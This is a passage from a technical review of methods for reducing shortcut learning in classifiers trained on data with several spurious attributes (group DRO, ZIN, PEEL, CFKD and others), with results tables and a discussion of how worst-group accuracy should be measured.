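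The multi-objective method's accuracy on different groups depends on how often it updates the weights. With an update at every step, accuracy was 84.2% on images where neither attribute conflicted and 80.8% where both did. With an update every 30 steps and a proportionally lower learning rate for the weights, the figures were 79.3% and 85.0%. The average stayed at about 83%, so it is a better summary of the method's performance than accuracy on fully conflicting images alone.

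On UrbanCars, the method reached 87.6% accuracy when both attributes conflicted and 91.8% on the training mix. No other method that Kim and colleagues compared did better on the fully conflicting images, but they left out domain-independent training, which reached 89.4% on those images and 89.0% on the training mix in experiments by Li and colleagues. The test set has only about 125 fully conflicting images, so the gap between the two methods on them is too small to favour either.

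The advantage disappeared on Multi-Color MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose left and right background colours are correlated with the digit. The left colour agrees with the label in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. On fully conflicting digits, ordinary training reached 20.8% accuracy, group DRO 52.3% and the multi-objective method 48.1%, so even with labels for both attributes, the last two methods misclassified about half of these digits. The multi-objective method had a slightly higher average over the four groups, 80.0% against 78.7%, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Following earlier work, Kim and colleagues chose the settings for this dataset using the test set, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

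They also took networks trained with labels for gender and age and tested them on images where a third attribute (a slightly open mouth) or a fourth (smiling) conflicts too.

| Method | Gender and age conflict | Mouth conflicts too | Smiling conflicts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| Group DRO | 74.6% | 61.4% | 29.6% |
| Multi-objective method | 82.6% | 70.0% | 43.1% |

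The multi-objective method still outperformed the others, but it lost 13 points with one unlabelled attribute and 40 with two. Kim and colleagues present the three-attribute result as evidence that the method scales to more attributes. But training used labels for only two attributes, so the test measures how well the networks handle unlabelled shortcuts, not how well the method would work with labels for three or four attributes.

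Part of the final drop may instead occur because smiling is partly a core feature. A smile raises the cheeks, so it may affect whether someone's cheekbones look high in a photograph. If so, these faces would be harder to classify even for a network that used no shortcuts.

### When the examples inside a group change

All the methods so far treat the training examples of a group as a fair sample of that group in use. With ten or 40 examples this is doubtful, because a small sample can easily miss a common variant. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* presents a version of group DRO that prepares for changes inside each group as well as changes in the group shares. The distributions it considers are

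$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_g \beta_g Q_g \; : \; \beta_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\ W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g \right\}$$

As in group DRO, the shares $\beta_g$ can take any values. Each group's training distribution $P_g$ can also change to a nearby distribution $Q_g$. No part of the distribution can move farther than $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, measured by the distance $W_\infty$ in the network's representation just before the final layer, and no example can move to another label. The limit is larger for small groups, so they can change more. On Waterbirds, the limit for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

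The exact worst case is hard to compute, so the training algorithm minimises an upper bound on it. Each step has four parts:

1. Choose a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Shift the example's internal representation in the direction that most increases the loss, but no further than $\epsilon_g$.
3. Increase the group's weight according to the loss at the shifted point, as in group DRO, and rescale all the weights.
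4. Update the network to reduce the weighted loss at that point.

This could also help against memorisation, because a network that fits only the exact training examples may have a high loss at nearby points. The experiments tested the method on changes inside the smallest group, and the table shows worst-group accuracy with and without such a change.

| Dataset | Change in the smallest group | Group DRO, no change | Hierarchical, no change | Group DRO, changed | Hierarchical, changed |
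|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Upright in training, rotated 90° in testing | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in testing | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | Blond men without glasses in training, with glasses in testing | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The hierarchical method was clearly better than group DRO on the changed CelebA, though its average accuracy was one point lower. On the changed Waterbirds, it gained two points. The result for rotated digits is uncertain because group DRO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.2 points. On the unchanged datasets, the two methods performed about equally.

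The change made Waterbirds harder for both methods. With corrected labels and no change, group DRO reached 94.1% and the hierarchical method 95.1%. Both seem to do better after the change because the original dataset wrongly labels three species of landbird as waterbirds.

Each of these datasets has one spurious attribute and four groups. The formula applies equally to groups formed by several attributes. Those groups are smaller, so changes within them are probably a bigger problem. These experiments don't show whether the benefit extends to such groups.

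### Groups without training examples

If a group has no training examples, weighting it has no effect. Resampling has no examples to draw, upweighting has no loss to multiply, and group DRO and the multi-objective method get no gradient from the group. The hierarchical method can include representations that no training image has, but it starts from each group's training examples, so it cannot do this for an empty group.

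In the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious, two pairs of dog breeds exchange backgrounds between training and testing, so none of the eight groups in the test set has any training images. If the eight training groups are the same size, upweighting gives every training image the same weight, so it is identical to ordinary training and should get the same score.

Unequal weights would not solve the problem either. A network can have zero loss in all eight training groups whether it recognises each breed by shape alone or uses background to pick the pair of breeds and shape to pick the breed within it. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, and so is their maximum, so neither upweighting nor group DRO can favour the better network, which uses shape alone. This fits the experiments of Lynch and colleagues, where group DRO did only slightly better than ordinary training on this version. Both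 methods still did much better than the background-based rule would, probably because training tends to find solutions that use some of both background and shape.

The same argument applies to UrbanCars without its 20 fully conflicting images. A network that predicts from the background and object when they agree, and from the car only when they disagree, could then fit the images in every remaining group perfectly, including the 760 in which exactly one attribute conflicts.

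Empty groups are hard to avoid as the number of attributes grows. Kim and colleagues had difficulty finding more than five suitable attributes in existing collections of natural images, even in CelebA, which has 40 labelled attributes. As they added more, some groups often became empty. Protecting an empty group requires new or edited images with the missing combination of attributes, or an assumption from outside the data about which features determine the label.

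## What can be done when the spurious attributes are not labelled?

Spurious features cannot be identified from training data alone when the attributes are unlabelled. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that two accounts of how the data arose can fit equally well even though a different feature stays reliable under each. Any method that works without labels therefore depends on information from outside the training data. Some methods assume that networks learn shortcuts first. Others start from a list of likely shortcuts, or from edited images that a program or a person has checked.

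### Two explanations for the same data

The proof starts from an example with two features and two labels. Suppose the features are the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit, and each indicates one of the labels.

| Shape | Colour | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | Agrees | 63.75% |
| Agrees | Conflicts | 11.25% |
| Conflicts | Agrees | 21.25% |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 3.75% |

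Shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases and colour in 85%. In one account, shape determines the label, apart from random errors in 25% of cases, and colour is spurious. The data come from two equally large environments, and colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second account, colour determines the label, apart from random errors in 15% of cases, and shape is spurious, agreeing with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Under either account, pooling the two environments gives exactly the table above.

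A classifier that follows colour is right on 85% of the pooled data. If the spurious feature later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this classifier's accuracy falls to 10% under the first account and stays at 85% under the second. A classifier that follows shape would score 75% under the first account and 10% under the second. An algorithm that receives only the pooled inputs and labels has no basis for choosing between the two accounts.

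Lin and colleagues built both versions with real digit images and tested several methods on the reversed data:

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

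EIIL's training accuracy was 72.5% in one version and 74.0% in the other, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone, so it evidently relied on shape both times. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. It did well in both versions because the environment labels show which feature's agreement with the class label varies between environments.

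Lin and colleagues then proved that for any such mixture of environments, some other process generates the same data with different stable features. Methods without attribute labels can still work in practice, but only if their assumptions suit the task. EIIL, JTT and Learning from Failure all assume that an early or simple network relies mainly on the spurious feature. That is plausible for Waterbirds, where the background is easy to recognise, but it would be wrong for a program that sorts tomatoes by ripeness, because colour is both the easiest feature and the core one.

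Their own remedy uses an extra variable recorded with each example, such as a date, a location or other metadata. The method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into $K$ environments using only this variable. It trains one classifier shared by all environments and one separate classifier for each, on the same features, and calculates

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ R_k(\text{shared}) - R_k(\text{separate}_k) \big]$$

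where $R_k$ is the loss in environment $k$. The sum is large if the features include one whose relation to the label differs between environments. ZIN chooses the division that makes the sum as large as possible and trains the features to keep it small.

For chest X-rays, the patient's sex or hospital could serve as the extra variable, since chest drains are stronger evidence of pneumothorax in women than in men in the CheXpert data. If a dataset has several shortcuts, the strength of each has to vary with this variable, because a shortcut that is equally strong in every environment adds nothing to the penalty and the network can keep using it.

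### Guessing groups from a model's errors

Like JTT, most methods without attribute labels treat a first model's mistakes as a sign of conflicting examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how well this works with one shortcut. Suppose the attribute agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of examples, and the first model's prediction follows the attribute except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases. The share of conflicting examples among the model's errors is then

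$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, conflicting examples make up 72% of the errors, compared with 5% of the data.

With two shortcuts, the result depends on which of them the first model uses. In UrbanCars, background and object each originally agree with the label 95% of the time. The table shows how often they would agree if the first model used no information about the car and training then gave equal total weight to the examples it classified correctly and those it got wrong.

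| What the first model follows | Background agrees after reweighting | Object agrees after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 50% | 95% |
| Object only | 95% | 50% |
| Both, with a random guess when they disagree | 72.5% | 72.5% |

A first model that follows only the background gives no information about the object, because the two are independent given the label. A model that follows both equally would help to correct for both, but only partly. Real networks learn the two at different times, which is why JTT and EIIL reduced different shortcuts when the first model was trained for one epoch than when it was trained for two.

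Garg and colleagues repeat the split instead of relying on one early model. Their neural classification tree sorts the examples of each class into an easy branch, for those the network classified correctly, and a hard branch, for those it misclassified. It then trains a separate output for each branch and splits the branches again in the same way. For a new image, the highest-scoring branch gives both the label and a guess at the group. A second split could in principle reveal a shortcut that the first one missed, but the calculation above covers only the first split and a single attribute.

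The hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water, 73% of blond men in CelebA and 84% of digits with a conflicting colour. On a set of skin images where coloured patches accompany benign lesions, they received only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. These figures do not include the aligned examples that also reached the hard branches.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the examples by a score, called the margin, instead of by errors. After a period of ordinary training, it averages the internal representations of each class. An example's margin is its similarity to the average of its own class minus its similarity to the average of the other class. Conflicting examples should have low margins, because they have a background or other attribute typical of the wrong class. *ProME* splits the training set at the median margin and penalises differences between the two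 halves in loss and in which classifier would be best for each.

Wang and colleagues report that conflicting examples made up 68% of the low-margin half and 1% of the other half, so about a third of all examples were conflicting. A median split cannot separate conflicting examples nearly as well when they are rare. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training images are conflicting, so they could make up at most 10% of either half. In UrbanCars, even if a perfect ranking put every image with any conflict into the low-margin half, each attribute would still agree with the label in 90% of that half.

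*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate method that tries to identify the attribute itself. It uses an image generator to break each picture into separate concepts and trains a simple classifier on them. It treats the concepts that most strongly influence the classifier's confident predictions as spurious, then uses them to define groups for group DRO. This makes the guessed attribute easier to connect to a visible property, but the method still assumes that the most influential concepts are spurious. It also merges all the selected concepts into a single group label, so it would not separate two spurious attributes such as a background and an object.

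### How accurate are inferred groups?

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared inferred group labels with the true ones. Most of its datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the smallest groups had only ten images each, eight for training and two for validation. The labels were inferred with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which calculates how much each part of an image or each internal feature contributed to a network's prediction. SpRAy then clusters images with similar patterns of contributions, on the assumption that images classified by a shortcut will have different patterns from the rest.

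Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images and outlined the clusters by hand. Even then, they got complete labels for only five of nine dataset versions. The table shows the groups where the attribute and label conflict.

| Dataset version | Spurious attribute | True group sizes | Inferred group sizes | Images with the right attribute in the inferred groups |
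|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, two small groups | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Artificial squares, one small group | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling faces, two small groups | Opacity of a watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Tissue slides, one small group | Colour cast of the hospital | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

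The 20% means that 6 of the 30 faces in that group had the right attribute, and the method missed four others that belonged there. For the tissue slides, accuracy was also low in the two larger groups of healthy tissue, at 71% and 65%. SpRAy gave no usable labels for gender in CelebA's hair-colour task.

Some of the failures occurred because the clusters reflected other attributes. In one version of the tissue slides, they separated images with a black bar across them from those without. In the hair-colour task, they often followed background colour instead of gender. Both attributes may have been real shortcuts. The bar, for example, appeared only in images of healthy tissue. Clustering can therefore find a shortcut nobody was looking for while missing the known one. Delzer and Bender could recognise this because they knew which attribute they wanted. Someone without that knowledge might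 have accepted the first clear clusters.

They then used the inferred labels to correct networks that had already been trained normally. The table shows the average of the four group accuracies on test data.

| Dataset version | No correction | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred labels | Last-layer retraining, true labels | Last-layer retraining, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
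| Squares, two small groups | 51.1% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Squares, one small group | 68.1% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 73.9% | 68.8% |
| Smiling faces | 51.3% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| Tissue slides | 75.4% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% |

On the two medical datasets, the improvement with inferred labels was less than half of that with true labels. Group DRO did slightly better with inferred labels in two rows, more likely by chance than because wrong labels helped. When a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing between models is close to guesswork.

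Errors in the validation labels separately made model selection worse. One method in the study penalises a network for reacting to the direction in its internal features that represents the attribute. On the smiling faces, it scored 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with inferred ones. Another candidate model trained with inferred labels was about as good as the best model trained with true labels, but Delzer and Bender chose a worse one because the validation labels were wrong.

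The conditions were unfavourable to both methods in the table. Last-layer retraining had only 32 images on most datasets, nearly all of which the network already classified correctly, and group DRO continued training a biased network instead of training one from the start. The experiments also dealt with only one attribute at a time, and with several attributes the groups to be inferred would be even smaller.

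### Last Layer Ensemble

A team that can name the likely shortcuts doesn't need to infer which images contain them. Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble for this case, and cite the impossibility result as a reason to assume that the types of shortcut are known. For each type, the team supplies an edit that alters it, such as changing the background or adding a random watermark.

Training on all the edited images together can fail because the edits interfere with each other. Altering textures, for instance, can make a watermark stand out more. Last Layer Ensemble therefore has one set of shared features and several output layers. One output layer trains on unedited images, and each of the others trains on images with one type of edit. A further classifier learns to recognise which edit an image has received. For a new image $x$, its probabilities serve as weights for the output layers'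 scores $f_d(x)$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, f_d(x)$$

If an image looks as though its texture has changed, the layer trained on altered textures has the most influence. The classifier that recognises edits does not adjust the shared features, since that could make them represent the shortcuts more strongly.

On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues trained Last Layer Ensemble on images with backgrounds and objects swapped between the two types of car. The background gap was 2.1 points, the object gap 2.7 and the joint gap 5.9, compared with 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 for ordinary training. In-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, so accuracy was 94.6% when only the background conflicted, 94.0% when only the object did and 90.8% when both did. All three figures are higher than those of domain-independent training, the best of the methods that use labels for both attributes. Last Layer Ensemble lost 0.9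 points of in-distribution accuracy relative to ordinary training, while domain-independent training lost 8.6.

This was a favourable test because the edits matched the only two shortcuts in the dataset. The edits were also easy to make because the car and the object are always in the same places, which is rarely true of ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet what each part of the method contributes. They used edits for watermarks, textures and backgrounds, and trained only the output layers of a ResNet-50.

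| Version | Accuracy lost with watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons | Accuracy lost with altered texture | Accuracy lost with a mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| One output layer for all edits | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
| Separate layers, equal weights | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
| Full method | 6.2 | 10 | 61.2 | 3.8 |

Weighting the four output layers equally did badly on watermarks, probably because only one of them had been trained on images with random watermarks. The full method did best on all four measures, although on cartons it beat a single output layer by only four images. The single layer did better on a fifth measure, which uses drawings and other artistic versions of objects. Even with the full method, altered textures lowered accuracy by 61 points, so an edit can target the right shortcut and still remove little of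 its influence.

### Edited images and the errors of the checker

Alavi proposes a procedure that also tests whether an edit matters to the network. It is called PEEL, for propose, edit, evaluate and learn:

1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to images, and let an automatic checker discard edits that changed the object itself.
3. Measure how much each type of edit changes the network's scores, compared with harmless edits such as mirroring the image. Keep the types with a larger effect, then audit a sample of the accepted edits and drop any type with too many errors.
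4. Retrain the network on edited images, with a penalty if an edit changes its prediction, and start again until no type of edit has an unusual effect.

Measuring scores instead of changed predictions matters when there are many shortcuts. When Alavi altered one of eight shortcuts drawn onto pictures of cats and dogs, the other seven usually kept the prediction the same. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight.

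The checker's most harmful mistake is to accept an edit that changed the core feature, which Alavi calls a false accept. For example, an editor meant to replace only the background might also turn a gull into a sparrow. If the checker accepts the image, it goes into the training set labelled as a waterbird and trains the network to treat the bird as an unreliable cue.

The voting rule shows how many false accepts a linear classifier can tolerate. If the core feature agrees with the label with probability $p$ and a share $\delta$ of the edited images are false accepts, the agreement falls to $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. The core feature's vote must still exceed $R_U$, the sum of the votes of the uncovered shortcuts. This holds as long as $\delta$ stays below

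$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R_U)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

For the earlier worked example, with agreement rates of 90% for the core feature, 95% for the background and 80% for the object, the formula gives these tolerances:

| Covered shortcuts | Combined vote of the rest | Agreement the core feature must exceed | False accepts tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2.94 | 95% | None |
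| Background | 1.39 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Background and object | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Edits that cover more shortcuts can tolerate more false accepts, because the weakened core feature has fewer shortcuts to outweigh. If the edits cover only the background and 12.5% of them are false accepts, the core feature agrees with the label in exactly 80% of images, the same as the object. If they cover both shortcuts, the core feature only has to agree with the label more often than chance. A checker that is accurate enough for a complete set of edits may therefore make too many errors for a partial one.

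Unequal classes further reduce the tolerance for false accepts. In the Waterbirds images with an added watermark, 21% of the birds are waterbirds. Alavi predicted that training could tolerate 10% false accepts with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. After this prediction failed, correcting for class sizes gave limits of 3% and 21%, which matched the results much better. With only the background covered, 5% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, it was still 85.9%. Removing the penalty for changed predictions raised it to 96.9%, perhaps because the penalty discourages the network from responding to the bird when there is a false accept.

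Memorisation makes a checker's mistakes more dangerous in the linear model. If the training data contain no exceptions, a single false accept can make the maximum-margin classifier ignore the core feature, because the uncovered shortcuts fit both the false accept and the genuine edits with a larger margin than any rule that uses the core feature. In a simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps. One genuine example in which an uncovered shortcut conflicts with the label is enough to make the classifier give the core feature some weight again. Real networks deteriorated more gradually. On the cat and dog pictures with all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.3% to 54.7% with 30% false accepts.

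An audit can catch the worst errors. In the bird experiment, Alavi added a deliberately bad edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the label. The audit found that all 50 sampled edits of this type were wrong and rejected this type of edit. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

### Exact and generated edits

The quality of the edits mattered more than the method of choosing them. Exact edits are available for Waterbirds and UrbanCars because their images are made by pasting parts together. For generated edits, a language model suggests possible shortcuts based on the network's mistakes, and an image generator alters the pictures. The table shows worst-group accuracy in Alavi's experiments.

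| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
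| Last-layer retraining, with group labels | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, PEEL did better than both methods that use group labels. It scored the same 94.1% on UrbanCars when a language model suggested edits based on the network's mistakes, replacing the hand-written list. However, the language model only had to match its suggestions to three ready-made operations, which swapped the background, the object or the watermark. The result is good evidence that mistakes can point to a shortcut, but weak evidence that a program can invent an edit to remove it.

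Generated edits raised the UrbanCars result to 72.0% on average, with a range of 64.8% to 76.8% across three runs. The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. A checker that looks only for damage to the object will also accept edits that change nothing. If each training image received one accepted edit, a background that had agreed with the label 95% of the time would still agree 56% to 82% of the time, so it would still partly predict the label.

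Generated edits did not help on CelebA. In one run, the audit removed the edit that changed gender directly, leaving one for beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs, no edits remained, so the procedure returned the original network. Hair colour and gender are harder to alter separately than a bird and its background. ShortcutProbe, which needs no edited images, reached 82.4% on CelebA. On Spawrious, ShortcutProbe did no better than ordinary training, while the generated edits helped.

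Alavi also let a network learn its own edits and used CLIP to check them. The edits painted over the object, but CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of them. However, edits do not always need to be carefully selected. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training on all 12 available types of rewriting reached 64.7% on a set of difficult examples, compared with 62.8% for the types chosen from the model's mistakes and 59.0% for ordinary training.

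### Counterfactual images and a teacher

PEEL measures whether a suspected shortcut affects the network, while counterfactual methods start with the network's prediction and find what would change it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) describes one such method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). For each image, a generator makes a small, realistic change that leads the classifier to give the other label. A teacher, who can be a human expert, then decides whether the core feature has changed.

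Suppose the classifier labels a woman in a portrait as blond, and the generator produces an image of a blond man that the classifier labels as not blond. The teacher confirms that the hair has not changed, so the new image is added to the training set with the label "blond". The images that the classifier gets wrong are often the ones missing from the training data. After the classifier is retrained, the generator makes new images and the process can repeat.

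The method could handle several shortcuts because its generator makes several different changes to each image. After altering one feature, the generator has to change the prediction in another way. The method can also fill a group that has no training examples. But the teacher's mistakes carry the same risk as PEEL's false accepts. If the hair colour did change and the teacher does not detect it, the new image trains the classifier to ignore hair colour.

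In the reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender, CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine dataset versions. It reached 94.5% on the squares with two small groups, well above group DRO with true labels, and 83.9% on the follicles, somewhat above the same method. On the tissue slides with one small group, it left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

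The comparison gave CFKD an advantage that most users would not have, because its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the same data, where the attribute no longer predicted the label. A human teacher would have had to judge four generated images for each original, or 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. Both authors also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent test would be valuable. The study treated only one shortcut at a time, so it does not test the claim about several.

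### Group labels in the validation data

Many methods described as working without group labels still use them on the validation set. This set is smaller than the training set, so fewer examples need labels. But someone must already know what the spurious attribute is to label it.

| Method | Use of group labels in validation |
|---|---|
| JTT and EIIL, as usually tested | Choosing the model |
| Last Layer Ensemble on UrbanCars | Choosing when to stop training |
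| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the final layer |
| ProME | Fitting the final layer, tuning it and choosing the model |
| Neural classification tree | None for choosing its depth |
| CFKD | None, but a teacher judges the images |
| PEEL | None, but it needs edits and an audit |

ProME shows how much group labels can matter. Its average worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA and Civil Comments was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of obtaining the margins that divide the training set. Margins from the network being trained gave 78.9% worst-group accuracy, and margins from a separate, fixed network gave 69.0%. When a new final layer was fitted to each version using group labels, the scores rose to 90.3% and 90.6%. The ten-point difference between the two ways of guessing the groups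 disappeared once true labels were available, so the final score is weak evidence that the guesses were good.

Last Layer Ensemble uses the labels less directly, only to decide when to stop training. Its results on UrbanCars still depended on a validation set balanced over both attributes. A team that knew about the background but not the object could not have built this set or known to supply an edit for the object.

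Researchers can choose settings without group labels in several ways. Garg and colleagues measure the lowest accuracy among the groups that their tree has inferred, and stop adding levels when that accuracy falls by more than chance would explain. Bender and colleagues use the share of generated images in which the teacher agrees that the core feature changed. Alavi trains for a fixed number of epochs and keeps the last model. The first two measures depend on the same inferred groups or teacher judgements as the training method, so errors in these can also make a poor model look good. A fixed schedule avoids that problem, but it cannot detect a shortcut that the edits missed.

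## How should robustness be measured when there are many groups?

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on a single group, usually one where every shortcut conflicts with the label. Accuracy on the other groups can fall by dozens of points without changing it. For a model that uses several shortcuts, it is therefore most informative to report accuracy for every combination of label and attributes. This requires enough test images in each group for a reliable estimate, and evaluators still have to choose which attributes define the groups.

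### Gaps, means and full tables

Let $a_g$ be the accuracy on group $g$, $w_g$ that group's share of the training set and $G$ the number of groups. In-distribution accuracy and the unweighted mean over groups are then

$$A_{\text{ID}} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g, \qquad A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g a_g$$

For a set $C$ of shortcuts, let $a_C$ be the accuracy on test images where exactly those shortcuts conflict with the label. The gap is

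$$\text{Gap}_C = a_C - A_{\text{ID}}$$

The table applies these measures to ordinary training and to subsampling with labels for the object only, two of the methods that Li and colleagues tested on UrbanCars. Each accuracy combines both types of car, and the figures for fully aligned images and for the mean can be calculated from the others.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Subsampling, object labels |
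|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, neither conflicts | 99.2% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy, only background conflicts | 82.3% | 32.9% |
| Accuracy, only object conflicts | 86.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy, both conflict | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| In-distribution accuracy | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| Background gap | −15.3 | −60.2 |
| Object gap | −11.2 | +2.5 |
| Joint gap | −69.2 | −62.4 |
| Unweighted mean | 74.1% | 63.9% |

Subsampling does better on lowest accuracy, 30.7% against 28.4%, but its mean is ten points lower because accuracy fell by 49 points on images where only the background conflicts. Its joint gap is also smaller, but mostly because its in-distribution accuracy is lower. Group DRO with background labels similarly helped on fully conflicting images but left the mean almost unchanged.

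The mean also has a weakness, since it doesn't distinguish a model with 75% accuracy on all four combinations from one with 100% on three and 0% on the fourth.

Users who have the accuracy on every group can calculate overall accuracy for whatever mix of groups they expect, which they couldn't do from a single summary score. If the background's agreement with the label falls from 95% to 80% and the object's stays at 95%, ordinary training would be right on 94.8% of images and subsampling on 83.6%. If the object's agreement falls to 50% instead and the background's stays at 95%, subsampling is slightly better, at 92.7% against 90.9%.

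Full tables grow quickly, because $k$ two-valued attributes have $2^k$ combinations of agreement and conflict. A shorter report could give the $k$ single gaps and the joint gap. The joint gap is essential, because on UrbanCars it was far larger than the sum of the single gaps.

### How many test images does a group need?

Published figures for the size of the UrbanCars test set differ. Li and colleagues give 500 images, or 62 to 63 in each of eight equal groups, while *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) lists 1,000, or 125 per group. The smaller figure may be a count per type of car. Single runs on Alavi's rebuilt version had worst-group accuracies of 64.8% and 76.8%, which are 81 and 96 correct images out of 125 and are impossible with groups of 62 or 63. This doesn't settle the original set's size, but groups of 125 seem more likely.

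If a group has $n$ test images and the model's true accuracy on it is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points with 125 test images and 5.5 points with 62 or 63. A 95% confidence interval extends about 8 or 11 points in each direction. In Waterbirds, where the smallest test groups have 642 images, the standard error would be 1.7 points. Averaging several training runs doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same test images.

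The minimum over several groups has a further problem. Even if the measured accuracy $\hat{a}_g$ of each group is correct on average, the lowest of them is too low on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat{a}_g\big] \le \min_g a_g$$

This happens because the minimum comes from whichever group happened to get unusually hard test images. The table shows how large this bias is for a model that is 90% accurate on every group, with about 1,000 test images divided equally among the groups.

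| Groups | Images per group | Expected worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 88% |
| 8 | 125 | 86% |
| 16 | 62 or 63 | 83% |
| 32 | 31 | 78% |

The same model therefore appears to get worse as the groups become finer. The bias is largest when the groups have similar accuracies, so it penalizes methods that make them equal. With eight groups of 125 test examples, a model with a true accuracy of 86% on every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 81.5% on average. A model with 84% on one group and 95% on the other seven would score about 84%, because the same group nearly always comes last. The second model would rank higher more often than not, even though its true worst-group accuracy is lower.

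One remedy is to find the worst group on validation images and report that group's accuracy on the test set. This accuracy has no downward bias, although the chosen group may not be the true worst one. Reporting the number of images in each group would also help readers judge small differences.

### The choice of groups

Merging groups can raise a worst-group score without any change to the model. *ExMap* uses versions of UrbanCars that merge the eight groups into four by counting only the background or only the object as an attribute. If only the background counts, images with a conflicting background are grouped together whether or not the object also conflicts. For ordinary training, Li and colleagues measured 82.3% accuracy when only the background conflicts and 28.4% when both conflict. On a test set with equal groups, the merged accuracy would be 55.4%, almost double the original lowest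 score, and the failure on images where both conflict would no longer be visible.

Civil Comments, a dataset of real text, records whether a comment mentions each of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion. Combined with the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, these give 16 groups, which can overlap because a comment may mention several identities. A common alternative records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight, which gives a single binary attribute and four groups.

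Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, use both versions and list their sizes:

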